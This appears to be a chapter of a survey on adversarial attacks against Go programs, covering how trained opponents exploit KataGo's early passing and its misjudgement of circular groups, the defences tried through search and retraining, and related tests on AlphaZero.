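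Wang and colleagues conjecture that KataGo's self-play had included very few examples of a player losing a won game by passing too soon. A commenter in xutw21's thread suggested that this is because a losing player in self-play keeps playing instead of passing, so most dead stones are gone by the time the game ends. Nobody in the discussion counted such examples in the training data, but the explanation fits the size of the error.

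The adversary also won games on every smaller board that Wang and colleagues tried, down to 7 by 7. On boards 12 by 12 or smaller, it sometimes played around the edge instead of concentrating on one corner.

### Opponents that follow a script

The adversary might have depended on some subtle arrangement of stones that confuses the network, as small changes to a picture can confuse an image classifier. To find out whether a crude plan would do, Wang and colleagues wrote four players that use no network at all:

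- Random plays any legal move with equal probability.
- Edge plays random moves in the outermost ring of the board that still has room.
- Spiral fills the same rings in anticlockwise order.
- Mirror reflects the opponent's last move across the diagonal of the board, a well-known beginner's strategy.

If KataGo passes and a second pass would win the game, all four pass as well.

Edge did best against Latest without search, winning 45 per cent of its games as White. Checkpoint 127, the strongest KataGo network of its size, lost all its games against both Edge and Random, which chose its moves at random.

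The scripted players' wins come mostly from komi, the 6.5 extra points White receives. When both colours have stones all over the board, few empty regions border only one colour. If KataGo passes early, each side scores little more than its stones, and komi can decide the game. The scripted players almost never win as Black, and on average they finish with fewer points than Latest. The trained adversary wins with either colour, often by more than 50 points. Its secure corner accounts for much of the difference.

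Training also made the adversary very specific to its victim, Latest. By the end, it won only about 22 per cent of its games against checkpoint 127, the network that lost every game to random moves. Latest loses to the scripts far less often than checkpoint 127 does, so further self-play apparently corrected part of the weakness, but not enough to stop an opponent trained against Latest.

None of the four scripts worked well once Latest had four visits per move.

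### How a few visits stop the attack

Search can detect the bad pass because the game ends two moves later. It scores a finished game by the rules instead of using the network's estimate, so the error that the policy and value outputs share does not affect that score.

An invented example shows the steps. KataGo can pass or capture a stone. The policy gives passing a prior of 0.90 and capturing a prior of 0.10, and the network values the position after either move at +0.98. The search constant c is 1, unvisited moves start at +0.98, and every later visit to the capture also returns +0.98. If KataGo passes, the opponent's most likely reply is to pass as well, which ends the game and is worth −1 to KataGo. The selection rule from earlier, Q + c·P·√N / (1 + n), gives these scores:

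| Playout | Score for pass | Score for capture | Move searched | Value returned |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.98 | Pass | +0.98 |
| 2 | 1.43 | 1.08 | Pass | −1 |
| 3 | 0.41 | 1.12 | Capture | +0.98 |
| 4 | 0.51 | 1.07 | Capture | +0.98 |
| 5 | 0.59 | 1.05 | Capture | +0.98 |
| 6 | 0.66 | 1.04 | Capture | +0.98 |
| 7 | 0.72 | 1.03 | Capture | +0.98 |
| 8 | 0.78 | 1.02 | Capture | +0.98 |

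The moves are tied before the first playout, so the search tries passing, which has the higher prior. The network also misjudges the position after the pass, so this playout returns 0.98. In the second playout, the opponent passes too, which ends the game and returns −1. This lowers the average for passing to (0.98 − 1)/2 = −0.01. After eight playouts, pass has two visits and capture has six, so a program that plays the most-visited move captures the stone. A program that chooses moves in proportion to their visits would still pass one time in four.

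The correction comes this quickly only if the network gives the opponent's pass a high prior. Suppose it gives that pass a prior of 0.05 and gives 0.95 to another reply that leaves KataGo's value at +0.98. With the other settings unchanged, the search first tries the opponent's pass on the 23rd playout, and passing remains KataGo's most-visited move until the 47th. David Wu, posting as icosaplex in xutw21's thread, suggested training the network on these positions both to avoid the first pass and to predict the opponent's pass in response.

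The attack's success rate falls quickly as KataGo searches more. With 200 visits, the adversary won all 160 test games against Latest without search, but only 15.3 per cent of games when Latest had 8 visits per move. Giving the adversary more search did not raise that figure. A-MCTS-S models KataGo as playing straight from its policy, so it plans around passes that KataGo no longer makes when it searches.

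To correct this, Wang and colleagues tested a second, recursive variant, A-MCTS-R. Each time the adversary's search reaches a KataGo turn, it runs a separate search to predict KataGo's move. This multiplies the computation required by roughly the number of visits KataGo uses. The recursive variant won 87.8 per cent of its games when KataGo had 8 visits, but 8 per cent when it had 16. At 32 visits and above, neither variant could exploit Latest.

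The first version of the paper reported much higher win rates against 32 visits, at 80 per cent for A-MCTS-S and over 99 per cent for A-MCTS-R. The abstract of a workshop version of *Adversarial Policies Beat Professional-Level Go AIs* claimed a win rate of more than 80 per cent against KataGo with enough search to be nearly superhuman. Wu tried to reproduce the results soon after they appeared. According to a message that a forum commenter relayed from a computer Go Discord server, he could make the raw policy pass, but even a tiny amount of search stopped KataGo from passing in the same positions.

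The commenter added that Wu thought a bug in KataGo's code for playing matches against itself was quite plausible. The notes for KataGo version 1.12.3 record a fix for a related bug, which under some settings could stop the search from treating two consecutive passes as the end of the game. But the fix applied to the modes that connect KataGo to other programs and analyse positions, while Wang and colleagues ran most of their tests in match mode. Another release, *Various bugfixes for search and training*, made the search more aware of rules that require players to capture dead stones before the end of the game. Its notes refer to a newly discovered "rare behavior oddity" but do not name the attack. The reason the first figures were so high is therefore uncertain, but the revised ones agree much better with what Wu found.

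### A ban on passing

Wang and colleagues also blocked the attack by changing KataGo's code. The modified program may pass only if it has no other legal move or if all its remaining moves lie inside its own pass-alive territory. It also may not play inside that territory, because it could fill in its own empty points until the opponent could capture the group.

The adversary lost all 1,600 games against this defended version of Latest, which confirms that it wins by making KataGo pass. The scripts also stopped winning, except for Mirror, which still won very occasionally.

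But sometimes passing is the right move. In a position called a seki, opposing groups share their last empty points, and the player who moves there first loses their stones, so neither should play there. In one example from Wang and colleagues, the ordinary KataGo passes as Black and wins by 8.5 points. The defended version has to play in the seki, where it loses its stones, and it loses the game by 25.5 points.

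In another run, Wang and colleagues started the adversary from an early KataGo network instead of random parameters. The adversary learned to exploit this weakness by consistently setting up seki positions, which beat the defended KataGo, but it lost to the ordinary KataGo.

The ban also makes KataGo play on after a game is clearly decided, which frustrates human opponents. It relies on a hand-written algorithm for recognising pass-alive territory, so it does not transfer directly to other games.

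KataGo's default settings already included a milder restriction on passing, which a later adversary exploited. FAR AI's *Iterated adversarial training* describes an adversary that stalls by passing in its first few moves. When KataGo is White, it could pass in reply and win by komi, but the restriction prevents this. Turning the restriction off defeats the adversary.

### Whether the loss is a technicality

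Many Go players thought the experiment proved nothing. In the published final positions, a human would say that KataGo had won, and critics in xutw21's thread pointed out that it would win under Chinese or Japanese rules. One, who gave their rank as 6 dan, called the research "completely worthless" because nobody uses the rules it exploits. In their view, KataGo passed because it had already won, and the scoring program then made a mistake.

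Gleave replied that the team had used KataGo's own code to score every game except those against the scripted players. For those, the team used its own script and checked that the results agreed with KataGo's. KataGo's network receives the rules as part of its input, and its training included Tromp–Taylor rules with the pass-alive exception. KataGo has optional features that make it pass more readily against humans, but Wang and colleagues had turned them off.

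Kellin Pelrine, a Go expert, objected that the attack exploited the exception. KataGo had trained under rules that did not require it to capture dead stones in pass-alive territory, he wrote, and now it was losing because it had left them there. Gleave pointed out that KataGo's territory in these games was not pass-alive, because the adversary could eventually capture the stones surrounding that territory if KataGo kept passing. The exception therefore did not apply, and KataGo would have lost under its training rules too.

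Pelrine then asked why KataGo didn't win by komi, since the adversary's corner was not pass-alive either. Gleave answered that the corner counted because it contained no KataGo stones. A single KataGo stone there, even a dead one, would have cancelled that territory and given KataGo the game. Pelrine accepted that the attack involved more than an exploit of the rules, and noted that KataGo was misjudging quite ordinary local positions. He later joined the team and co-wrote the 2023 version.

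A commenter on another forum made the same correction. He had accused the researchers of testing KataGo under different rules from those it was trained on. After looking up the definition of pass-alive, he wrote that the modification made no difference and that he had been wrong.

With 32 visits of search per move, the same network under the same rules is no longer tricked into passing. This is good evidence against the claim that KataGo was playing a different game. If its rules had treated the scattered stones as dead, search would have confirmed that the pass was safe, but search finds that the pass loses. This also answers another commenter's suggestion that the early pass was a virtue because it suited human users.

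Still, Wu told the team that these exact rules made up "a few %" of KataGo's training data. The share rises to perhaps 10 or 20 per cent if it includes near-identical rules whose differences, such as whether self-capture is allowed, should not matter for the attack. One author added in a forum discussion that none of the area-scoring rules KataGo has supported would have given it the win in the sample games. So KataGo had relevant training, but it may have seen very few positions in which this scoring detail decided the result.

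KataGo had the correct rules as input and passed in positions where passing loses under those rules, so passing there was an error in its policy, even if few Go players ever use the rule. The critics are right that the error would not matter in a game between people, because the players would agree to remove the dead stones.

### Whether a raw policy is a fair target

Wu accepted that the raw policy had this weakness. According to commenters who relayed his views from the Discord server, it didn't trouble him because the policy is meant to propose moves for a search, which largely fixes the problem. In xutw21's thread, he wrote that KataGo used about 1,500 visits per move for the self-play positions it trained on. In serious matches, it typically used millions or tens of millions.

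He still called the work good and interesting overall. He mainly criticized the claim that 64 visits made KataGo "near-superhuman". He argued that this might be true in positions like those from self-play, but that there was no reason to expect it in positions as strange as these.

Wu also gave an example from normal Go, an opening pattern known as Mi Yuting's flying dagger. It leads to many unusual positions, and several programs modelled on AlphaZero misjudged some of its variations badly, making mistakes that experienced human players could exploit. KataGo avoided the problem only because its developers also trained it on hand-picked variations. Wu thinks that the AlphaZero method produces superhuman play in positions similar to those from self-play, but that self-play may not cover all the important parts of a large game.

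Gleave answered the objection about search by saying that many systems have only a policy. Posting as ARGleave, he named OpenAI Five and AlphaStar, a program that played the video game StarCraft II. Both played without search, and he considered adding search to such systems a research problem. In Go, he pointed to the no-search bots on KGS.

These examples are accurate, but KataGo's policy isn't a good stand-in for every system without search, because it is meant to guide a search, while the policies of OpenAI Five and AlphaStar were meant to play on their own. When a critic raised this distinction, Gleave called it fair and said the team wanted to attack KataGo with more search. He thought the result was still some evidence about other policies, because earlier work had found similar weaknesses in less capable agents that played without search.

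Gleave and a commenter known as ummicantthinkof1 also disagreed about whether KataGo's policy should be expected to need search at all. Gleave reasoned that training transfers the results of search into the network, so the current policy alone should be comparable to an earlier network with search. The commenter argued that the search during training may explore dropping stones into the opponent's territory, find the moves that refute the plan, and reject it. The plan then never appears in a game, so the network never trains on the position where it would need the refutation.

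The commenter's explanation fits how KataGo trains, since the policy learns only from positions that occur in its games, not from every position the search examines. Gleave's comparison may well hold for average strength, but the policy may not inherit the search's ability to deal with moves that the search always rejects.

Wu suspected that any general solution might have to resemble search, by which he meant spending more computation to check a first impression. He wrote that people also react badly when they face something new and have only an instant to respond, but often do better with time to think. Gleave was sympathetic, and said the paper was partly meant to challenge the belief that a network that reaches human-level average performance will also become as robust as a human.

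The pass attack could not show whether search makes KataGo safe in general, because search has to look only two moves ahead to reach the end of the game, where the rules give the correct result. Most mistakes in Go take much longer to affect the score, so the search has to stop earlier and rely on the value output. Gleave expected that if the policy and value outputs were both badly wrong, search would reduce the problem without removing it. Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the version of KataGo that could not pass early. It found a weakness in how KataGo handles large circular groups, which remained even when KataGo searched millions of positions per move.

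## Circular groups in Go, an error that survives search and retraining

Wang and colleagues trained an adversary against the version of KataGo that could not pass early. It wins by capturing a large ring of KataGo's stones. In tests, it won all 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and 72 per cent of games when KataGo searched with ten million visits per move. That much search takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

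Training this adversary took the equivalent of 2,223 days on one V100 graphics processor, or about 14 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. It took this much because KataGo was searching up to 131,072 visits per move by the end of the training. The adversary played more than 2,300 games against the public on KGS and ranked around 17 kyu, a novice's rank.

### How the ring is captured

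Stones of one colour that touch along the lines of the board form a group. The empty points next to a group are its liberties, and an opponent captures the group by filling all of them. A group that encloses two separate empty points, called eyes, is safe because the opponent would have to fill both at once. If two opposing groups surround each other and neither has two eyes, the players race to fill each other's liberties, so each player needs to count them correctly.

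Wang and colleagues describe a game in which KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move and the adversary plays White. White's moves are poor from the start, and KataGo's estimated chance of winning is above 90 per cent before move 10. A strong human playing Black from that position would also have a large advantage.

At move 20, White starts building a small square group in one quarter of the board. By normal standards this group is dead, because Black can surround it and it has no room for two eyes. White plays most of its other stones near the edges, which gives Black control of the centre. Wang and colleagues suspect that this helps White later, because KataGo tends to ignore moves in an area where it is already strong.

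At move 74, White begins to use the dead stones. Over the next hundred or so moves, it leads Black into forming a group that loops around them and connects back to itself, and it gradually surrounds that ring from the outside. The ring is now trapped between White's stones inside and outside it. Black could still save it with a simple move that Wang and colleagues think even someone with a few months' experience might find, but KataGo plays elsewhere. At move 189, White closes the ring's last way out. The game goes on for another 109 moves, but Black cannot recover.

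The adversary used 600 visits per move in all of these tests:

| KataGo's visits per move | Ban on early passing | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (no search) | Yes | 1,048 | 100% |
| 1 (no search) | No | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 | Yes | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 | No | 1,000 | 97.3% |
| 1,000,000 | No | 50 | 82% |
| 10,000,000 | No | 50 | 72% |

The ban on passing makes little difference, so the adversary is not exploiting a side effect of the ban. The last two results come from only 50 games each, and the gap between them could easily be chance. In the ten-million-visit games, KataGo also split its search across 1,024 parallel threads, which tends to weaken a search of a given size somewhat.

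### Why more search corrects so little

Capturing a ring takes more moves than punishing a bad pass, so a short search does not reach the capture. Until shortly before the capture, KataGo's value output wrongly predicts a win for KataGo in nearly every position the search reaches, and the search averages these wrong estimates into Q. Wang and colleagues do not give this explanation, but it follows from how MCTS works and fits their data. In the games KataGo lost, it typically put its chance of winning above 99 per cent for most of the game, and the estimate often collapsed only one move before the capture.

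An invented example shows why the search takes so long to reach the capture. Suppose the policy gives each of White's attacking moves a prior of 0.05. While the values look equal, visits roughly follow the priors, so a line that needs three such moves gets about one visit in 8,000, one that needs four gets one in 160,000, and one that needs five gets one in 3.2 million. Once the search finds the capture, it visits that line more often, but the average still includes the earlier wrong estimates. If KataGo has ten harmless-looking moves that all fail to save the ring, refuting one leaves the other nine with high averages.

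More search does help in many positions. Kellin Pelrine chose ten positions from games that KataGo, searching with 1,600 visits, had lost to an earlier version of the adversary. Each position was KataGo's last chance to win. KataGo ranked a winning move first in two of them with 5,000 visits, five with 50,000, and eight with 500,000.

This test is better evidence for the value of search than the falling win rates, which could have fallen for other reasons. One is that the adversary models KataGo without its search, so the model becomes less accurate as KataGo searches more. At one million visits, the adversary lost nine of its 50 games, but in five of those it had reached a winning position and then let the ring escape. When Wang and colleagues let it simulate KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five positions. In two of them, simulating ten visits was enough. KataGo with search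 might therefore do worse against an attacker that modelled its search properly.

The final adversary, which trained against much more search, also set deeper traps. Wang and colleagues counted the moves between KataGo's last chance to win and the capture. The average was 6.4 moves in 25 games from the earlier version and 8.4 in 25 games that the final adversary won against KataGo at ten million visits. When they gave KataGo a billion visits in each of five positions from games it had lost at one million visits, it still chose a losing move in all five.

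The adversary's training history shows the same adaptation. About 40 per cent of the way through training, the adversary consistently beat KataGo's raw policy by capturing large groups, usually not rings. These groups were one move from capture when KataGo made its last mistake. This almost never worked when KataGo searched with 4,096 visits. The adversary then switched mostly to rings, but it did not win consistently against search until near the end of training, when its traps took at least three moves to close.

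### Wu's liberty-counting hypothesis

David Wu thinks KataGo counts some of a ring's liberties more than once and so greatly overestimates the ring's safety. He explained why in a comment on a 2023 forum post, *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. KataGo's network at the time was convolutional, so each layer combined information only from neighbouring points. To count the liberties of a long group, it had to pass information along the group over many layers.

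In a simplified version, the stones of a group form a line and have numbers from one end to the other. Stone i touches l(i) liberties. At each step t, it takes the count from the stone before it, adds its own liberties and passes on the total:

m_t(i) = l(i) + m_(t−1)(i − 1)

All the counts start at zero. In a line, stone 1 has no stone before it, so the count at stone i stops rising once it includes the liberties of stones 1 to i. A second count running the other way covers the remaining stones. In a ring, stone 1 takes its count from the last stone, so the same liberties are counted again. If a ring of 20 stones has five liberties, each count reaches five after 20 steps and ten after 40. A real network learns each layer separately and may not follow this arithmetic exactly, but the example shows how a method that works for lines and branches can fail for loops.

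To count a ring correctly, the network would have to keep track of where each liberty came from, or which parts of the ring it had already counted. Wu argues that this is harder to learn and uses more of the network's capacity. He estimates that large rings whose safety is in doubt occur naturally in less than 0.1 per cent of games, so a network gains little from learning to handle them (see the discussion of the loss function). This is a rough estimate, based on his impression that a notable case comes up in top professional play only every few years and is then usually news. Small rings, such as the stones around a single eye, are so common that the network learns to handle them anyway.

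Wu's main evidence comes from editing positions that KataGo misjudged. He changed a few stones to break the ring while keeping the inner group surrounded. The misjudgement consistently went away, whether the ring's liberties were mostly on the outside or shared with the group inside.

The forum post had objected that miscounting could not fully explain the error, because KataGo solves simpler problems in which a surrounded group has liberties on the inside. Wu replied that this supports his view, since KataGo fails on such problems only when a large ring is present. He was more than 70 per cent confident that the explanation is broadly right.

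Wang and colleagues looked for the error inside the network. They compared pairs of positions that differed by a stone or two, only one of which contained a complete ring, although the state of the game was almost the same. At layer 26, two or three of the 256 channels, each of which holds one number per point of the board, differed strongly across the whole board. They found no comparable pattern in earlier layers. The same channels also differed between the original network and one that had trained on rings. As a control, they made a similar small change to a position where the ring was already broken, and the channels did not change.

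This shows that the network responds to the ring itself, as Wu's hypothesis requires, but not that these channels count liberties. Differences between the original and retrained networks started to grow some layers earlier, so the error may begin before layer 26. As a next step, Wang and colleagues suggest changing the channels directly, which could show whether they cause the misjudgement.

KataGo's inputs also include some liberty counts computed by a hand-written routine. Wang and colleagues mention these counts as a remedy for an older problem, in which Go programs overlooked that a large group could be captured on the next move. The counts may partly explain why KataGo's estimate so often collapses just before a ring is captured, but this is a guess.

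### Other programs and human players

The adversary can beat programs it never trained against. It won eight of 132 games against Leela Zero (6.1 per cent) and five of 142 against ELF OpenGo (3.5 per cent), with both programs searching enough to be superhuman. In these games it still used KataGo's network to predict its opponent's moves. A member of the team pointed out in the forum discussion that winning even 3.5 per cent of games against the world's best human would correspond to a rating in the top 250, far above the adversary's general level.

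Wu also entered test positions by hand into Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another independent program based on AlphaZero. All three badly misjudged the rings. He thinks the win rates were low mainly because the adversary had trained only against KataGo, though the programs' different styles may also make rings easier or harder to set up.

Pelrine learned the attack from the adversary's game records and carried it out without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games on KGS against the strongest bot then playing there, a version of KataGo run by someone outside the team. He also beat it after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat practically any opponent. He beat KataGo and Leela Zero even when they used 100,000 visits per move. Other players have since used the attack to beat KataGo, Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's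 FineArt.

The forum post describes a method that strong amateurs can use. The player makes a small group inside the program's territory, lets the program surround it, and loosely surrounds the program's stones in turn. The player then starts filling those stones' liberties, even if the race looks lost by an ordinary count, because the program often plays elsewhere instead of defending.

Some commenters thought it misleading to say that humans had beaten the best Go programs, since another program had found the strategy at great expense. The post's author compared it to using a computer to prepare for a chess match, where the player still gets credit for the win. Both descriptions are fair, but the human wins also show that the attack does not depend on an exact arrangement of stones that only a search could find, since a person can understand the idea and apply it in new games.

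### Training KataGo on rings

When KataGo's developers added attack positions to its self-play in December 2022, about 0.08 per cent of games started from them. Wu picked the positions by hand from the adversary's games. He also spent several hours adding contrasting examples, in which the same group had a different number of liberties or a different number of eyes that looked false but were real. The share of games starting from attack positions later grew to a few tenths of a per cent as online players found other kinds of circular group.

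This worked well against the original adversary. By May 2023, the adversary won only 118 of 2,000 games (5.9 per cent) against a retrained network playing without search, and none of 400 when that network searched. Wu reported that the network's policy and value outputs on many such positions had changed dramatically within two months, which he took as further evidence that rings had been very rare in the earlier training data.

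However, Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the retrained networks, using about 1,155 V100 days of compute. It won 47 per cent of 400 games against the May 2023 network at 4,096 visits, and seven of 40 games at 100,000 visits. It still captured rings, but in the game they show, the ring was in the middle of one side instead of in the corner. Retraining had increased the compute the attack needed. From a rough extrapolation, Wang and colleagues estimated that a win rate above 90 per cent at 4,096 visits would take about 10,000 V100 days, whereas the original adversary had passed that level against the original network after about 1,200.

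Tseng and colleagues also attacked later networks. KataGo's December 2023 network had trained on rings for more than twice as long as the one from May that year, but an adversary that had been trained further beat it in 65 per cent of games at 4,096 visits. In February 2024, Wu added positions from that adversary's games to KataGo's training. Tseng and colleagues then trained another adversary, which used a larger, more oblong ring and won 56 per cent of its games against the May 2024 network at 65,536 visits.

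### The gift attack

Tseng and colleagues also found an attack on the December 2023 network that does not use a ring. They started training from an early version of the original adversary that had not yet settled on rings, to encourage a different strategy. The attack relies on the superko rule, which prevents endless games by forbidding any move that recreates an earlier board position.

KataGo needlessly plays a second stone next to a single stone of its own, and the adversary captures both. KataGo could normally capture the capturing stone in return, but the superko rule forbids this because it would restore the position from before KataGo added the second stone. KataGo loses two stones for nothing, and the adversary arranges the board so that the exchange also revives one of the adversary's own dead groups.

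KataGo had trained with superko rules, and one of its network's inputs marks the moves they forbid. Even without the rule, the exchange would have gained it nothing. The adversary won 91 per cent of its games when KataGo used 512 visits, well above the 64 at which this network becomes superhuman. Training the adversary took 6 per cent of the computing power used to train KataGo. The adversary won much less often when KataGo searched more, so search seems to be a better defence against this mistake than against the error with circular groups.

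The forum post left open whether KataGo had one or two faults that extra training could fix, or many faults that new adversaries would keep finding. The gift attack shows that KataGo has weaknesses other than circular groups even when it searches enough to be superhuman. But most of the attacks that work reliably against large amounts of search still use circular groups, so the evidence suggests one fault that is unusually hard to remove and others that are easier to overcome with more search.

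### Nine rounds of attack and defence

KataGo's developers wanted to keep its strength in ordinary games, so they used few adversarial positions. Tseng and colleagues tested a more intensive version, starting with the original KataGo network as the victim and the original adversary. In each round, the victim played 18 per cent of its training games against the latest adversary and the rest against itself, and then the adversary trained against the improved victim. Nine rounds produced a victim called v9.

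With 256 visits per move, the victims soon won more than 95 per cent of their games against the previous round's adversary. They rarely reached 100 per cent, although the adversary was still bad at Go. At about four visits per move, they remained vulnerable even to adversaries they had trained against, but they usually won with 16 or more. So the training was effective when combined with a small search, but the policy was still unreliable with almost no search.

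The ninth adversary, trained against v9, won 42 per cent of its games when v9 searched 65,536 visits per move, and up to 90 per cent when v9 searched less. It was trained with 26 per cent as much computing power as v9. Like all the earlier adversaries in the experiment, it captured rings, but the rings differed in size, position and the shape of the stones inside them. Humans find these variations about equally easy to defend against, but victims that learned to handle one did not reliably handle the next.

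An outside attacker would not have access to the victims from the earlier rounds, so Tseng and colleagues also trained a new adversary without them. Trained with less than 5 per cent of the computing power used to train v9, it won 81 per cent of its games against v9 at 512 visits. But at 4,096 visits it won only 4 per cent, and further training had stopped helping. The original adversary had improved much faster against the original KataGo when KataGo searched heavily. Iterated training therefore gave v9 some protection when it searched deeply, at least against this attacker.

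Across the experiment, finding attacks took 18 times as much computing power as training against them. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a Go program might become fully robust if it trained against enough different attacks. Researchers would need either a way to find attacks with less computing power or a network that learns more from each one. Tseng and colleagues also suggest updating the victim while attackers are still learning to beat it, instead of keeping it frozen.

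### Replacing the convolutional network

If convolutional networks miscount because each layer combines information only from nearby points, a transformer might avoid the error because each of its layers can directly combine information from any two points on the board. Wu wrote in 2023 that he had no idea whether this would help.

Tseng and colleagues tested this with their Go transformer, a 16-layer network of a type designed for images, trained entirely on self-play games. It won two of three games against professionals. The original adversary, without further training, beat it in 2.5 per cent of games at 512 visits. An adversary trained against it won 78 per cent of games at 65,536 visits, again by capturing rings. A human expert could carry out the same attack. The transformer misjudged rings even on boards as small as 11 by 11.

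Tseng and colleagues conclude that convolutional networks are not the cause of the weakness. The result shows that a network without convolutions can have it, but a transformer could still learn a step-by-step way of counting that fails on rings. The result is also consistent with Wu's point about scarce data, because the transformer learned from self-play too. Its training took 563 V100 days, a small fraction of KataGo's, so it had less opportunity to learn rare positions. Tseng and colleagues suspect that self-play itself is the cause, since a program has little reason to explore unusual positions when its opponent has the same habits. They do not rule out that a much deeper transformer would do better.

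Ju, Wu and colleagues (2024) got more encouraging results with a network that alternates convolutional and transformer blocks. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, they trained this mixed network and a purely convolutional one on a million games between strong human players. On positions with rings, the mixed network's mean squared error was 1.07, compared with 2.58 for the convolutional one. In a test based on 24 games from Wang and colleagues, the estimated chance of a successful attack fell from 70 to 24 per cent. The mixed network was also stronger in matches against KataGo networks with equal thinking time, winning 60.9 per cent of its games, compared with 53.6 per cent for the convolutional one.

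Ju and colleagues trained both networks on the same human games, so the architecture probably accounts for much of the difference. But existing games are an easier test than a new adversary. The networks that KataGo's developers trained on rings also did well against the original adversary, then lost to a new one trained against them. The most recent KataGo network that Tseng and colleagues tested dates from May 2024, so their results do not show whether the transformer networks that KataGo adopted in 2026 misjudge rings. Their own transformer shows that changing the architecture does not by itself guarantee that a network will judge rings correctly. A convincing test would train a new adversary against the 2026 networks, both with and without search.

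## AlphaZero-style networks tested by trained opponents and by added stones

Two other groups tested AlphaZero-style programs around the time of the attacks on KataGo. In *Approximate Exploitability* (2022), Timbers, Bard and colleagues trained an opponent that won most of its games against DeepMind's AlphaZero, even when AlphaZero searched. In *Are AlphaZero-like Agents Robust to Adversarial Perturbations?* (2022), Lan, Zhang and colleagues added one or two irrelevant stones to positions from real Go games. For all four programs they tested, they found at least one position in most games where the added stones led the program to choose a losing move.

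### How a program learns a best response

Fixing the victim's strategy turns a two-player game into a single-player one. The victim's replies become part of the environment, like the roll of a die, and the strategy that scores highest in that environment is a best response to the victim. An ordinary learning method can therefore search for that strategy.

Timbers and colleagues train an attacker, the responder, with AlphaZero's training method. When the responder searches, it takes the victim's replies from the victim's policy output, as the adversary trained against KataGo does. The responder therefore doesn't simulate AlphaZero's search, although AlphaZero does search in the actual games.

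The method also works for games with hidden information. Before each simulation, the program samples the hidden part of the game from its exact probabilities, given the victim's actions. Suppose a victim is equally likely to hold a strong or a weak hand, and raises with 90 per cent of its strong hands and 30 per cent of its weak ones. After a raise, the chance of a strong hand is 0.9/(0.9 + 0.3), or 75 per cent, so three quarters of the simulations start from a strong hand. The program must list every possible hidden state, so the method only works for games where that list fits in memory. Go has no hidden information, so the program skips this step.

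### Tests where the right answer is known

Timbers and colleagues checked their method on small games, where a computer can work out the best response exactly. The opponents included strategies from an equilibrium-finding algorithm, stopped after ten rounds so that some weakness remained. In Goofspiel, a bidding game with cards, and in cut-down versions of Scotland Yard, where detectives chase a hidden fugitive across a map, their method achieved between 94.9 and 99.9 per cent of what the exact best response did. It also won every game of Go and Connect Four against a player that moved at random.

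Training an opponent against a player also shows how hard the player's weakness is to find, which exact exploitability does not. In a small poker game, a player that always folds and an unfinished equilibrium strategy had nearly the same exploitability, 1 and 1.01, but the trained opponent learned to exploit the folding player much more easily.

### AlphaZero's results in Go

Timbers and colleagues first trained the responder against two versions of AlphaZero, each using 800 simulations (visits) per move. In the first version, the value output learned from game results, as in the original program. In the second, it learned from the network's own estimates 25 moves later. The second version was stronger, winning about 77 per cent of the games between the two, but the responder won about 40 per cent of its games against it and only about 20 per cent against the first.

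Timbers and colleagues conclude that the weaker version is less exploitable, and warn that a developer who only played the two against each other would miss this. The conclusion may be true, but these win rates don't establish it. A copy of AlphaZero would win half its games against AlphaZero, so a responder's 40 per cent win rate does not show that its victim is exploitable. The gap between 20 and 40 per cent could also mean that the responder learned faster against one version than the other.

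A gradual training schedule worked much better. The responder started against AlphaZero without search and then faced it at 10, 50, 100, 200, 400 and finally 800 simulations, keeping what it had learned at each stage. The paper's text gives the result as "around 90%" without stating how much search AlphaZero used. Wang and colleagues read the training curve as a 90 per cent win rate against AlphaZero without search and 65 per cent at 800 simulations. On a scale from 0 to 0.5, these win rates put AlphaZero's exploitability in Go at 0.40 or more without search and 0.15 or more at 800 simulations.

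Both figures are lower bounds because the responder, x̂, is only one of the strategies that the victim, σ, could face:

u(x̂, σ) ≤ max over x of u(x, σ)

The responder can fall short of the maximum because its training stops too early, because its network cannot represent the best strategy, or because it models AlphaZero without its search. The shortfall can be large in Go, where a change in the responder's training raised its win rate at 800 simulations from 20 or 40 per cent to 65 per cent. A low win rate may therefore mean that the victim is robust or that the responder is weak, and the near-perfect scores in small games don't settle which is true in a game as large as Go. A high win rate is much easier to interpret, although luck affects the result of any finite number of games.

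This matters if developers use learned responses to train a program as well as to test it. *ApproxED* (2023) describes two methods that estimate exploitability from learned best responses and adjust the players' strategies to reduce that estimate. The methods did better than earlier ones in several games where players choose from a continuous range of actions. In a game like Go, though, the estimate could fall because the learned responses had become worse at finding weaknesses, so developers would still need to test the program against a new attacker.

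### How strong the victim was

The responder needed far fewer resources than AlphaZero. Timbers and colleagues set its training at 100,000 learning steps, compared with AlphaZero's 800,000, and used about 128 of Google's TPU chips to generate its games. AlphaZero used 4,000 chips of an earlier generation for this, according to the appendix of *Approximate exploitability*.

It is less clear how good AlphaZero was at 800 simulations, because this version never played against people or against KataGo. Wang and colleagues estimated its strength through other programs with known results:

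| Point of comparison | Estimated strength of AlphaZero at 800 simulations |
|---|---|
| GnuGo, an older Go program | 3,174, about the world's top 300 |
| Pachi at 100,000 simulations | 3,419, about the world's top 100 |
| Pachi at 10,000 simulations | 3,813, just below the best human |
| AlphaGo's 2016 match against Lee Sedol | Slightly stronger than Lee Sedol |

The estimates differ by more than 600 points, partly because AlphaZero is so much stronger than GnuGo and Pachi that comparing it with them gives only a rough measure of its strength. So the responder beat a player of at least professional strength, possibly superhuman. KataGo lost to its adversary even when it used enough search to be clearly superhuman.

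The published Go results also don't show whether the responder was good at Go in general, because it played only AlphaZero and the random player. Human amateurs beat the adversaries trained against KataGo, but none played the responder. Still, the responder's small amount of training makes it unlikely that it learned to play better Go than AlphaZero.

### What the responder may have exploited

The 2022 paper does not describe how the responder won. According to a commenter in a later forum discussion, an earlier version described the exploit as a glitch in how AlphaZero evaluated passing at the end of the game. The commenter thought this sounded much like the pass attack on KataGo and suggested that further training could probably fix it.

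If the exploit did involve passing, it is unclear why 800 simulations failed to remove it. AlphaZero's policy may have given passing a low prior, so that the search seldom reached the two passes that end a game, but this is only a guess. In the earlier invented example of KataGo's losing pass, a low prior on the opponent's reply delayed the discovery that the pass loses from the second playout to the 23rd.

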